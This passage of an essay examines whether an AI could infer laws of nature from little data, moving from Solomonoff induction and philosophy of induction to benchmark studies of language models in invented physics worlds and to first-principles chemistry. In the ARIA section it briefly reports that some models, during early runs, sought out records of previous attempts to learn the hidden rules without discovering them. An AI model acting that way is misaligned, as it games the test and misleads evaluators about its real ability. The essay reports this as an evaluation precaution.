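titotal gives roughly this force but then uses the same number for the acceleration, forgetting to divide by the mass. Each apple actually accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, more than ten times titotal's figure. In ten seconds it moves a little over a nanometre, about the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms, rather than the width of one. titotal also says that the apples would take five days to collide in empty space. If we treat them as points, the time is

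(π/2) × √(0.5³ / (2 × 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.2)) ≈ 107,000 seconds,

or about 30 hours.

These corrections do not help Yudkowsky much, because a webcam cannot detect a movement of one nanometre or a tenth of one. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction between the two apples. When the English scientist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he used large balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

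### Laws that fit the same video

An AI that thought of universal attraction could still explain the apple's fall by supposing that a planet lies below the picture. The planet would have to be about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away. titotal lists some simpler explanations. The ground might pull everything with a constant force, the apples might have some invisible property like electric charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship.

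Some readers defended the planet. They thought that anyone who had the idea of attraction would soon wonder what lay outside the picture, and that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions. Both points are reasonable, but the video does not support this guess over the others. If gravity follows an inverse-square law, it is stronger at the bottom of a one-metre fall than at the top by a fraction of

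2 / 6,371,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

where 6,371,000 metres is the radius of the Earth. With an inverse-cube law the fraction would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and with a constant force it would be zero. A webcam that measures positions to one part in a thousand cannot tell these apart.

The possibility that the room is an accelerating spaceship is even harder to rule out. According to the equivalence principle, nothing that happens in a small enough region can show whether objects are falling under gravity or the room is accelerating. If general relativity is true, we could not tell the two apart by filming one apple over a short distance, even with a much better camera.

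The differences between Newton's and Einstein's predictions are smaller still. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections from general relativity are of the order of

GM / (c²R) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where M and R are now the Earth's mass and radius. This is more than a million times too small for the webcam. Good software might use the apple's whole outline to locate it to a hundredth of a pixel, but the effect would still be over ten thousand times too small. Without such software, the AI could average many measurements. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so it would need about 2 × 10¹² of them. At 30 frames a second, that takes more than two thousand years. Even this would not be enough, because a correction that changes every fall in the same proportion looks just like slightly stronger or weaker gravity, and the AI has to learn the strength of gravity from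 the same video.

titotal finally reveals that the pictures in the article, one of an apple and one of grass, came from computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity. Someone who looked at them and inferred either theory would have been wrong about how the pictures came about.

Some of titotal's readers replied that a real photograph contains more information than a drawing. The lens bends colours by different amounts, for example, and an AI might infer the nature of light from this and then relativity, much as Einstein started from electricity. But a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, through red, green and blue filters, and many different mixtures of light produce the same three numbers.

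Another reader argued that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples, since apples depend on chemistry. This is true, so the existence of an apple is evidence about physics. However, an AI could use this evidence only if it had some reason to think that the red patch was a piece of fruit. The evidence would also support quantum mechanics rather than general relativity. As far as we know, an apple would look and taste the same if gravity followed Newton's law exactly.

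### Is general relativity simple?

Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he only said the AI would consider general relativity. In *Changing the Definition of Science*, he describes how it might get there. The AI notices that the apple's position changes with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises Newton's laws. It dislikes gravity acting instantly at a distance, so it looks for a theory with a maximum speed, then decides that general relativity "might be worth testing".

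A clever mind could think along these lines, but the apple gives it no reason to take most of these steps. Algebra leads to formulas with an unknown constant K, and nothing in the video suggests that K is not zero. The last words also suggest that Yudkowsky expected the AI to need more observations before it believed the theory.

The AI might also consider general relativity because the theory is simple. One reader suggested that Einstein's equations might be about as simple as Newton's law for a mind as used to curved geometry as we are to flat. The equations fit on one line, and Lovelock's theorem shows that a few general requirements almost determine them. We tend to forget that flat space also needs a description, because we learned that description at school.

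titotal replied that Newton's law takes fewer symbols, and that a programmer who wanted to simulate a falling apple would use neither theory and just make it accelerate at a constant rate. The reader objected that this confuses a theory that is easy to run with one that is short to state, and that Solomonoff's prior counts only length. That is correct, but constant acceleration is also shorter to state. titotal did concede that general relativity may have been the simplest theory for someone who knew everything that Einstein knew about light and electricity.

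Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Einstein's Speed*. He imagines a history in which physicists keep Newton's theory and add one correction after another, for Mercury's orbit and for atomic clocks that run fast in aeroplanes, until someone finds that general relativity replaces them all. They could have found general relativity with much less data if they had looked for simple equations earlier. But they had some observations that Newton's theory did not explain, and a video of a falling apple contains none.

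A program in Solomonoff's sense also has to print the pixels, so it must describe the shape of the apple, the lighting, the lens and the image format as well as the laws of physics. One reader guessed that this might take a megabyte. These details add length to both Newton's theory and Einstein's, so they mostly cancel when we compare the two, but not when we compare either with a theory that describes less. A theory of universal gravitation has to include a planet to make the apple fall, whereas a rule of constant acceleration does not. Another reader suspected that Solomonoff's method would even rank more complicated laws higher if they made the images easier to describe.

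Suppose that general relativity, together with the planet, takes 100 more bits to specify than constant acceleration. (The number is invented, and the real one may be much larger.) Its prior probability is then lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the three frames do not reduce that difference. If the AI tried the shortest programs first, at a rate of a billion billion per second, it would need about 40,000 years to try 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

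Mathematicians do not search in this way. Riemann found his geometry by thinking about surfaces, and a superintelligence might well think of general relativity too. But it could just as well do so before anyone switched on the camera, and then it would not have learned the theory from the apple. Yudkowsky may be right if he meant only that the AI would have thought of the theory by the third frame, but he was wrong if he meant that the frames would give it much reason to believe the theory.

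### A puzzle for human readers

In June 2022, *contest an alien message* tested on a small scale whether people can do what Yudkowsky's characters do. Readers of the online forum LessWrong received an unexplained file that supposedly came from a friend at NASA. They had two weeks to work out what process had produced it, and could help one another.

They took two days. Someone noticed that every eighth byte (a group of eight bits) nearly always had one of four values, and others recognised a common format for storing decimal numbers. The file turned out to hold 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Many of them were half of an earlier number, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. One reader finally found the rule. It takes two neighbouring numbers x and y from the list and adds three new ones to the end:

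xy + 1, x − y and y − x.

If either number is greater than 2 or less than −2, the rule instead adds half of x and moves on by one place. The reader's program reproduced the file exactly.

This is an impressive piece of induction from about 134,000 bits. But *alien message contest solution* admits that the puzzle was a little too easy. The "aliens" used the same number format as ordinary computers on Earth, so the solvers could use what they already knew about people. The file also recorded every step of the process, whereas a video of an apple records a few effects of a much larger system. The organiser adds that such a puzzle is trivial to make nearly impossible, using a generator designed to produce random-looking numbers. *Challenge* followed with a harder file from a program of similar length. Its creator expected nobody to solve it and thought people are very bad at inferring even fairly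 simple programs.

### Where does the prior come from?

The solvers succeeded partly because they tried the right kinds of rule first. A superintelligence with no experience also has to try some hypotheses before others, and it cannot have learned from experience which to try first.

Solomonoff's answer is to prefer short programs, but how long a program is depends on the programming language. In a language that has a single command for general relativity, the theory is very short. *Realism about the external world* gives the standard result, which is that changing from one universal machine U to another machine V changes the prior by at most a constant factor:

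c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x).

A universal machine is one that can imitate every other machine. Because c and C stay the same however much data comes in, researchers usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant. But if it takes 1,000 bits to translate between two languages, the priors can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Enough of the right data will overcome that difference, but three frames that fit every theory equally well will not. *Realism about the external world* counts a result as a prediction of its own theory only if the result holds for every choice of machine. By this standard, Solomonoff induction makes no prediction about how seriously an AI would take general relativity after three frames.

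The difficulty with Solomonoff's approach also arises in machine learning, where "no-free-lunch" results show that every learning method needs assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. For example, if all sequences of good and useless loaves are equally likely, no method predicts the next loaf better than chance. Sterkenburg points out that the exact results depend on how we define the learning problem and success, and that if we demand little enough, a method can succeed without such assumptions.

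Solomonoff induction seems to avoid this, because it can learn any sequence that a computer could generate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, defends it as a general solution to the problem of choosing a prior. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes nature is computable, and it is hard to see how to check that. He also considers a more modest defence, like Reichenbach's for induction in general. On this defence, the method will do nearly as well as any that a computer could follow, even if nobody can show that it will succeed. This is true, but a computer could not follow Solomonoff's method itself, so nobody can adopt it.

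### Hawthorne's argument

In 2002 the British philosopher John Hawthorne argued that if induction can justify beliefs at all, people have a priori justification for some contingent claims about the world. Brian Weatherson and other philosophers have since given similar arguments. We can use the bread example to see how they work.

Suppose that ten good loaves give a man good reason to expect that the eleventh will be good. Before he eats anything, he can consider the claim that either at least one of the first ten loaves will be useless or the eleventh will be good. He already seems entitled to believe it. Eating the ten loaves teaches him only that the first alternative is false, so it cannot be his reason for accepting the whole claim. Yet the claim is contingent, since there are possible worlds in which ten good loaves are followed by a useless one. And unlike the claim that the metre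 bar is one metre long, it does not owe its truth to a decision about how to use a word.

Probability theory supports part of this. The man who treats all proportions of good loaves as equally probable gives ten good loaves a probability of 1/11 and eleven a probability of 1/12. The claim is false only if ten good loaves come first and then a useless one, so its probability before he eats anything is

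1 − (1/11 − 1/12) = 131/132,

or about 99.2 per cent.

However, the man who treats all sequences as equally probable gives the same claim a probability of 1 − 1/2,048, or 99.95 per cent. He is confident only because he doubts that the first ten loaves will all be good. If they are, his confidence in the claim drops to 50 per cent, while the first man's drops only to about 92. Hawthorne's argument therefore requires the man to be justified, before eating, in a confidence that would drop only a little after ten good loaves. The calculation does not show that either man is justified.

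Many Bayesians would therefore reject the argument at the start. On what Sterkenburg calls the establishment view, a rational person's beliefs must obey the rules of probability, but no single prior is correct. Ten loaves then support a conclusion only relative to a prior that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. This view is consistent, but it implies that someone who expects bread to stop nourishing people tomorrow may be as rational as someone who expects it to continue.

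One could also reply that the loaves justify the man's expectation directly, and that he has no justification for the either-or claim until he has eaten them. This is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Ten good loaves never make the claim more probable, so it is strange to give them as his reason for believing it.

If Hawthorne is right, the rationalists have an example of reason supporting a contingent claim about nature. But the claim is very general, something like the claim that nature is fairly regular or that simple patterns tend to continue. An AI justified in preferring simple laws would still have good reason to prefer constant acceleration to general relativity until it observed something that constant acceleration could not explain, such as the orbit of Mercury.

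## AI systems set to find laws they were not taught

Yudkowsky's superintelligence is imaginary, but researchers can already give a real AI system observations and check which laws it infers. These experiments can test whether the system finds a law of nature that nobody taught it, and how much it has to be given first.

Such tests are hard to design because most current AI systems were trained on physics textbooks. A system that gives the right formula for falling bodies may have memorized it. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using programs trained on no text, by training models only on old books, and by inventing worlds whose physical laws differ from those in the textbooks.

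### Laws from supplied measurements

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a program that looked for laws in recordings of real pendulums and oscillators. It used symbolic regression, in which the computer assembles formulas at random from measured quantities and operations such as multiplication, keeps the ones that fit the data best, and alters and combines them to make new ones. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, the search produced a formula for the total energy. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had no prior knowledge of physics.

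They wanted formulas whose value stays the same while the pendulum moves, as energy does. But this search also finds useless formulas, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. So they scored each formula by how well it predicted the change in one measured quantity relative to another.

Suppose a weight on a spring is at position x = 0.6 and moving at speed v = 0.8, in units that make x² + v² constant. For x² + v² to stay constant, v must change by

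−x / v = −0.75

for each unit that x increases. A moment later, the recording shows that x has risen by 0.008 and v has fallen by 0.006, which is the same ratio. The formula x² + 2v² predicts −0.375, so it gets a poor score. The square of x² + v² does just as well as x² + v² itself, which is one reason the program also had to prefer short formulas.

In a 2012 comment, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer found that this kind of scoring had Hamilton's equations and Newton's second law built into it. Hamilton's equations state how a system's energy determines its motion, so a program that scores formulas by them starts with a good deal of mechanics.

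For a weight on a spring, the scoring assumes only that some quantity stays constant, but even that assumption comes from physics. Leibniz and the followers of Descartes argued for decades about which quantity it was, and someone with no idea that nature conserves anything would not have looked for one. Schmidt and Lipson also chose what to record and gave the program sines and cosines, which the formulas for a pendulum require. The program found formulas that nobody had typed in, but it relied on measurements and a physicist's idea of what a law looks like.

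In 2025 Keyon Vafa and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT examined whether a system that predicts well has found the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted each planet's next position very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its answers. If the transformer had learned Newton's law from the orbits, the formula should have resembled it. Instead the formulas were nonsense, in one case with a sine inside another sine, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

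The trouble was not a shortage of data, because orbits are enough to reveal an inverse-square law. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to go round. In a circular orbit, acceleration is proportional to the distance divided by the square of the period, so Jupiter's acceleration, as a fraction of the Earth's, is

5.20 / 11.86² ≈ 0.0370.

An inverse-square law gives 1 / 5.20² ≈ 0.0370.

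Newton reasoned from orbits to gravity, so the result does not show that reasoning cannot do this. Vafa's transformer had learned only to predict the next position in an orbit, which it could do by continuing the ellipse. Astronomers did the same, without a law of force, for most of the century between Kepler and Newton. The failure is therefore evidence about this model and the way it was trained. A system rewarded for short formulas, or asked for an explanation, might do better with the same orbits.

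*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider trend in AI discovery away from explicit equations. Early discovery programs, including Schmidt and Lipson's, produced equations that people could read. The best-known recent successes, such as the weather model GraphCast, predict very well without any explicit equation. Human physics moved in the opposite direction, from tables that predicted eclipses to Kepler's formulas and then to Newton's principles. The paper's table of discoveries by humans and by AI has only a question mark for new mathematical frameworks found by AI. The paper attributes the trend to what people have chosen to build, so the trend is weak evidence about what AI could find if developers designed it to look for laws.

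### Physics before Einstein

When a language model has read modern physics, it is easier to test its memory than its ability to make discoveries. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that would avoid this problem. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes the test as giving an AI system all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

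By 1911 physicists already had special relativity, Riemann's mathematics of curved spaces, the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, Eötvös's evidence that different materials fall at the same rate, and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. The test therefore starts after what many people consider the most creative step. A system that passed it would have reasoned brilliantly from other people's observations, which an empiricist can accept.

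A more general proposal, the Einstein Test, would let the AI ask for experiments. A committee picks a past breakthrough and gives the system everything people knew before it. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, a team of experts supplies the result. If the experiment was not possible then, the system can design its own approach, and the team has the experiment carried out. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

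This would show which experiments the AI would choose to do, which a reading list cannot. But the testers also have to tell the system which problem to work on, and it is hard to do this without hinting at the answer. For example, mentioning Mercury to a student of gravity in 1911 would have helped a great deal, because Newton's theory already accounted for the orbits of most of the planets.

Michael Hla trained a small language model, Machina Mirabilis, on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hla gave it prompts about experiments that led to modern physics and concluded that it was too small to reason meaningfully.

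His prompts supplied the experimental results. That makes the task much easier than the one physicists faced in 1900, when they had many unexplained results and did not know which ones mattered. Suppose someone tells a model that dim ultraviolet light knocks electrons out of a metal but bright red light does not, and asks what this implies about light. The person asking has already picked out an important anomaly and hinted that the explanation lies in the light rather than the metal. A good answer would show that the model can interpret a result, but not that it would have thought of the experiment or noticed that the result was odd.

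Equally, a bad answer from Machina Mirabilis tells us little about reasoning in general. According to a rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, developers get the most out of a given amount of computing if they use about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model of this size that is

20 × 3.3 billion = 66 billion tokens,

three times as many as Hla had. Far less text survives from before 1900 than from the age of the internet, so a test with an early cut-off has to use a weak model.

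A later cut-off allows more training text, but that text includes more of the physics the model is meant to work out. Talkie-1930 is another model trained on old text, which could include full accounts of general relativity, so it is unsuitable for Hassabis's test. Researchers could still test it on discoveries after 1930, such as the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission in 1938.

Later knowledge can also leak into a collection of old books. A library may list a textbook under 1890 when the scanned copy is a reprint with a 1925 preface that mentions Einstein. Modern physics may also leak in when developers train the model to answer questions, if they use a modern model to write or grade the practice answers. Leakage makes successes hard to interpret, and so far the models' small size has made failures hard to interpret too.

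### Can a language model "jump"?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, doubts that better training texts would be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he concludes that a current large language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity.

Besides deduction and induction, Zahavy discusses abduction, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, but that Einstein needed abduction.

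Zahavy rules out induction because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data. An AI that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have explained Mercury's orbit by adding a hidden planet, as some astronomers did. Deduction could not help either, because it cannot supply its own premises. In his account, Einstein found his premise by imagining what it feels like to fall freely or to stand in an accelerating lift. A language model has no body and has never felt anything, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of finding such a premise. He suggests giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

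According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he grants that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as picking the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms, and denies only that they can invent a cause for which nobody yet has words. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. A model that passed Hassabis's test would therefore not refute the claim, because Einstein had published the crucial assumption by 1911. A test of the claim would need a model trained only on texts from before 1907.

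I think Zahavy gives imagination too much credit and measurement too little. In an accelerating lift far from any planet, a hammer and a feather reach the floor together because the floor accelerates towards them. To see that this resembles gravity, one has to know that gravity also makes all bodies fall at the same rate. Nobody can feel that accurately, so Newton used pendulums and Eötvös used a balance. Einstein himself calls equal fall an "experimental law" in a passage that Zahavy quotes.

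Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds a century were tiny compared with the whole orbit but much larger than the uncertainty in the measurements, so it is also misleading to say that there was almost no error to learn from. A program that keeps a list of results it cannot explain would record the discrepancy, though one that reduces its average error might ignore it. The hidden planet was a reasonable first guess, since astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by the same kind of reasoning.

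*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) uses a single example to argue that abduction does not require a body. Someone gave an AI model a diagram from a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves. The model suggested that the mathematics at the centre of the diagram was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map matter from slight distortions in the images of galaxies, and then verified the suggestion. Farmer counts such a case as abduction only if the prompt did not supply the correspondence, the model stated exactly what corresponds to what, the correspondence had a checkable consequence, and the check came afterwards.

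One case, if it happened as described, is enough to refute the claim that something can never happen. But this discovery was about two pieces of mathematics, so a proof can settle it without any new measurement. The model may also have read about both subjects in training. Farmer does not present the episode as evidence of general ability, and proposes a set of tests called DAB-30 to find out how often models can make such discoveries.

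*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports another objection, from Yong Zheng-Xin. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations without imagining a lift. His route was largely deductive, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle with spin 2. But these premises also depend on observation. Gravity acts over very long distances, so the particle must have no mass or almost none. Masses attract each other, which rules out spin 1, and gravity bends light, which rules out the simplest theory with spin 0. Einstein also could not have taken this route in 1911, because quantum field theory did not yet exist.

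Balani and Panda's own example is the German physicist Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give out infinite energy, and in 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in packets whose size is proportional to the frequency. He did not need to imagine any bodily sensation to do this. They conclude that language models lack something else, a penalty for being wrong. On their criterion, a system can produce a truly new axiom only if its computation uses more physical resources as its error grows.

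The example is a good argument against the need for a body, but their account of the history is doubtful. In October 1900 Planck learned of new infrared measurements that contradicted the accepted formula. He found a formula that fitted them, and only then looked for a derivation, which led him to the energy packets. Shalyt and colleagues likewise class his first formula as a fit to data without an underlying principle.

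A physicist's brain presumably uses about as much energy on a wrong calculation as on a right one. Balani and Panda cite a test in which a model with 70 billion parameters scored 100 per cent on familiar problems and 17 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its choice of words barely changed. That suggests a model may not detect when a problem is beyond its ability. It does not show that making errors use more energy would solve the problem, and they have not tested this.

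These arguments all concern how particular discoveries happened. Testing current models on a law that no one has written about helps show what they can do.

### Invented worlds

Zhang gave three language models written descriptions of three worlds. In the first, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. For each world, a model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and stated the rules the observations suggested. It then made the rules precise, used them to predict numbers in new situations and reviewed its own work.

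The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in the world of F = mv, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics.

This could happen in a world where F = mv. There, a cart moves at a steady speed while someone pushes it steadily, and stops when she stops. If she pushes for twice as long, it goes twice as far, whereas under Newton's law a cart starting from rest without friction would go four times as far. A model that reverts to Newton's law will correctly predict that the cart goes further, but get the distance wrong. Physics students often make the opposite mistake and reason as if F = mv were true in our world.

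These failures look like limits of the models' reasoning, since the models stated rules and then did not follow them. When an earlier step contained an error, the models also reported no error in their reviews in at least two-thirds of cases. But there were only 15 attempts per world, and the scoring was strict, because a model that failed at any stage before the review failed the whole attempt. Two other language models judged the answers, and their reliability varied from world to world, so a person had to check the cases where they disagreed most.

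Zhang's models could not do experiments. If the observations did not settle a question, they had no way to find out more.

NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks that Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, has a model try to find physical laws by choosing the inputs to simulated experiments and observing the results. The tasks cover 12 areas of physics, and each uses an altered version of a known law. The best models could find some of the laws, but they did much worse when the systems were more complicated or the measurements contained a little noise. Letting models write and run code helped the weaker ones but could hurt the stronger ones, which tended to start fitting formulas before they had explored enough.

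In June 2026, ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, ran a more open-ended test. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules unlike anything on Earth. A system called Albert, in which copies of a language model play roles such as theorist and technician, had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to find the rules.

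In the chemistry world, Albert found all five rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. In ecology, physics and genetics, it found at most three of the five rules with either model, and there were some rules that no model found. Newer models did considerably better than models from six months earlier.

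The scoring was kind to the models. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding every rule in one attempt, it has a chance of

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

of doing so at least once in three. They also did not subtract anything for false rules, so a model that found three rules and made up two more scored the same as one that found three and stopped. On the other hand, they gave no credit for partly correct rules.

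In early runs, some of the models looked for the records of previous attempts and tried to use them. Such records could let a model learn the rules without discovering them itself, so Rowstron and Chadha sealed off each run. They have also kept the rules secret so that future models will not read about them. This is a good precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the rules nobody found were unusually hard or whether the instruments gave a fair chance of finding them.

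### Nobody says what to look for

In NewtonBench and ARIA's tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell models this in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 language models in a simulated room with some balls and boxes and told them to explore. In 14 versions of the room, one law of physics was different. For instance, two balls might rise whenever they were close together. A fifteenth version followed ordinary physics. A model had up to 100 turns to push, throw and lift things, and could also build apparatus such as a pendulum.

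A report counted as a discovery only if it described the law correctly, including when it applied, and the model's own experiments supported it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 16.7 per cent of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models never did.

The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 5 described the law correctly in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but none of its reports had enough experimental support. Gemini 3.7 Flash used only about 11 turns on average. In one room, a force drove a red ball north but stopped briefly whenever anything was pushed or thrown. Both Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again by itself. Gemini carried on with its planned tests, but GPT-6 Astra dropped its plan, measured the delay and worked out that each push or throw stopped the force for ten units of time.

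In the room with ordinary physics, which served as a check, 36.1 per cent of all reports contained a claim of an altered law or an explanation that the evidence did not support. DeepSeek Flash, for example, inferred that a grey tile was slippery because a ball had rolled further on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, so it may have started faster.

Yang and colleagues also changed the conditions for GPT-6 Astra. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 42 runs, three in each altered room, and the numbers in the last column are calculated on that basis.

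| Conditions | Laws discovered | Runs out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 16.7% | 7 |
| Told that laws may be altered, with a clue | 28.6% | 12 |
| Up to 500 turns instead of 100 | 14.3% | 6 |
| No building of apparatus | 4.8% | 2 |

Extra time did not help because the model usually stopped after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions still open. It lacked data because it stopped collecting it when it could have continued. When told what to look for, it made more discoveries in fewer turns, which suggests that part of its difficulty was noticing that there was something to explain. Even with a clue, it missed most of the laws.

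The judge was also a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same company as the only model that succeeded. That does not show that the judge was biased, but a second judge, either a person or a model from another company, would make the result more convincing.

### With and without experiments

None of these studies tests the same model in the same world both with and without experiments. In ARIA, Albert could always run experiments, while the models in Zhang could only read. Both studies used GPT-5.5, but their worlds and scoring were so different that comparing its results would tell us very little.

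The last row of the table comes closest to such a comparison. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 7 runs with apparatus and in 2 without it. But it could still push and throw things without apparatus, so this compares better experiments with simpler ones. The numbers are also small. If the runs are independent and apparatus makes no real difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six.

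How many experiments a system needs depends partly on how well it chooses them. Rowstron and Chadha also asked models to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When the models could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 could also keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, it needed only about 22.

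A better comparison would be simple to set up. Researchers could let one model experiment freely in an invented world, give a second copy the complete record of those experiments, and give a third the same number of observations chosen at random, then ask each for the laws. If the second copy did as well as the first, choosing the experiments would matter only because of the data they produced, and a good enough set of data could replace them.

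In some easily constructed cases, the third copy would fail however well it reasoned. In one of Yang and colleagues' rooms, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls could have been swapping colours, or each could have been switching between red and blue by itself. Both explanations fit every collision between a red ball and a blue one, so a model could not tell which was right even after seeing a million of them. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the same observations fit several incompatible theories. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which should both stay red if they were swapping colours and both turn blue if each was switching. Both stayed red, which ruled out switching.

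## Protein structure: calculating from known laws

The models in those invented worlds had to find the laws, but physicists have known the laws governing ordinary matter for almost a century. In 1929 the British physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble".

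Locke conceded that someone who knew the particles of hemlock could predict its effects. Chemists now know the particles of many substances and the laws that govern them. Can they calculate how a substance behaves without observing it?

### The cost of an exact answer

Dirac was referring to Schrödinger's equation. Its solution, the wave function, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of a molecule's electrons, and a chemist can use it to calculate the molecule's energy and many other properties.

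Each electron has three coordinates. If we allow only ten positions along each, one electron needs 10³ = 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need 10⁶ rather than 2,000 because they repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the other is. n electrons need 10³ⁿ numbers. A water molecule has ten electrons, so it needs 10³⁰. A crystal of ice contains far more than three water molecules, but even three need 10⁹⁰ numbers, which is more than the number of protons in the observable universe.

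Dirac recommended looking for approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which rests on a 1964 proof by the physicists Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn. They showed that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how much electric charge they put at each point. Describing the density at the same resolution takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. The proof does not supply the rule that turns a density into an energy, and nobody has found a usable exact one, so theorists have proposed hundreds of approximate rules.

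Coupled-cluster theory keeps much more of the wave function and is usually more accurate. However, its computing time is proportional to the seventh power of the number of electrons (O'Neill, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy*). Twice as many electrons take 2⁷ = 128 times as long, and ten times as many take ten million times as long.

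Both are first-principles calculations, which means they start from the basic laws of physics rather than fitting the answer to measurements of the property in question. Experiments still affect which approximation people use. Chemists trust coupled-cluster theory partly because it reproduces measurements on small molecules in gases, and they tend to abandon DFT rules that fail on familiar materials. Some DFT rules rely more on reasoning than others. SCAN, a rule from 2015, was designed to meet 17 conditions that theorists can prove the exact rule satisfies, and its designers used simple systems such as single atoms to settle what the conditions left open.

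### The melting point of ice

*Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on ice. Four are versions of DFT. The fifth, MB-pol, is a formula for the forces between water molecules, which its designers fitted to coupled-cluster calculations on groups of two or three.

Even DFT is too slow for a long simulation of hundreds of molecules, so Li and colleagues ran it on a limited number of snapshots of water and ice and trained a neural network to reproduce the energies and forces. They then used the network to simulate the liquid and the crystal at many temperatures. The stable form is the one with the lower free energy, which is ice at low temperatures and liquid water at high temperatures. The melting point is the temperature at which their free energies are equal.

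| Method | Calculated melting point | In Celsius | Density of water minus density of ice (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 273 K | 0° | 0.083 |
| MB-pol | 262 K | −11° | 0.100 |
| revPBE0-D3 | 303 K | 30° | 0.010 |
| revPBE-D3 | 313 K | 40° | 0.018 |
| SCAN0 | 322 K | 49° | 0.072 |
| SCAN | 330 K | 57° | 0.069 |

All five methods correctly predict that ice floats, but the four DFT methods also predict that water is solid at 25°C. SCAN gives the least accurate melting point, despite the proven conditions it satisfies. Li and colleagues still consider it the best compromise of the four, because it does better on density and takes less computation than SCAN0.

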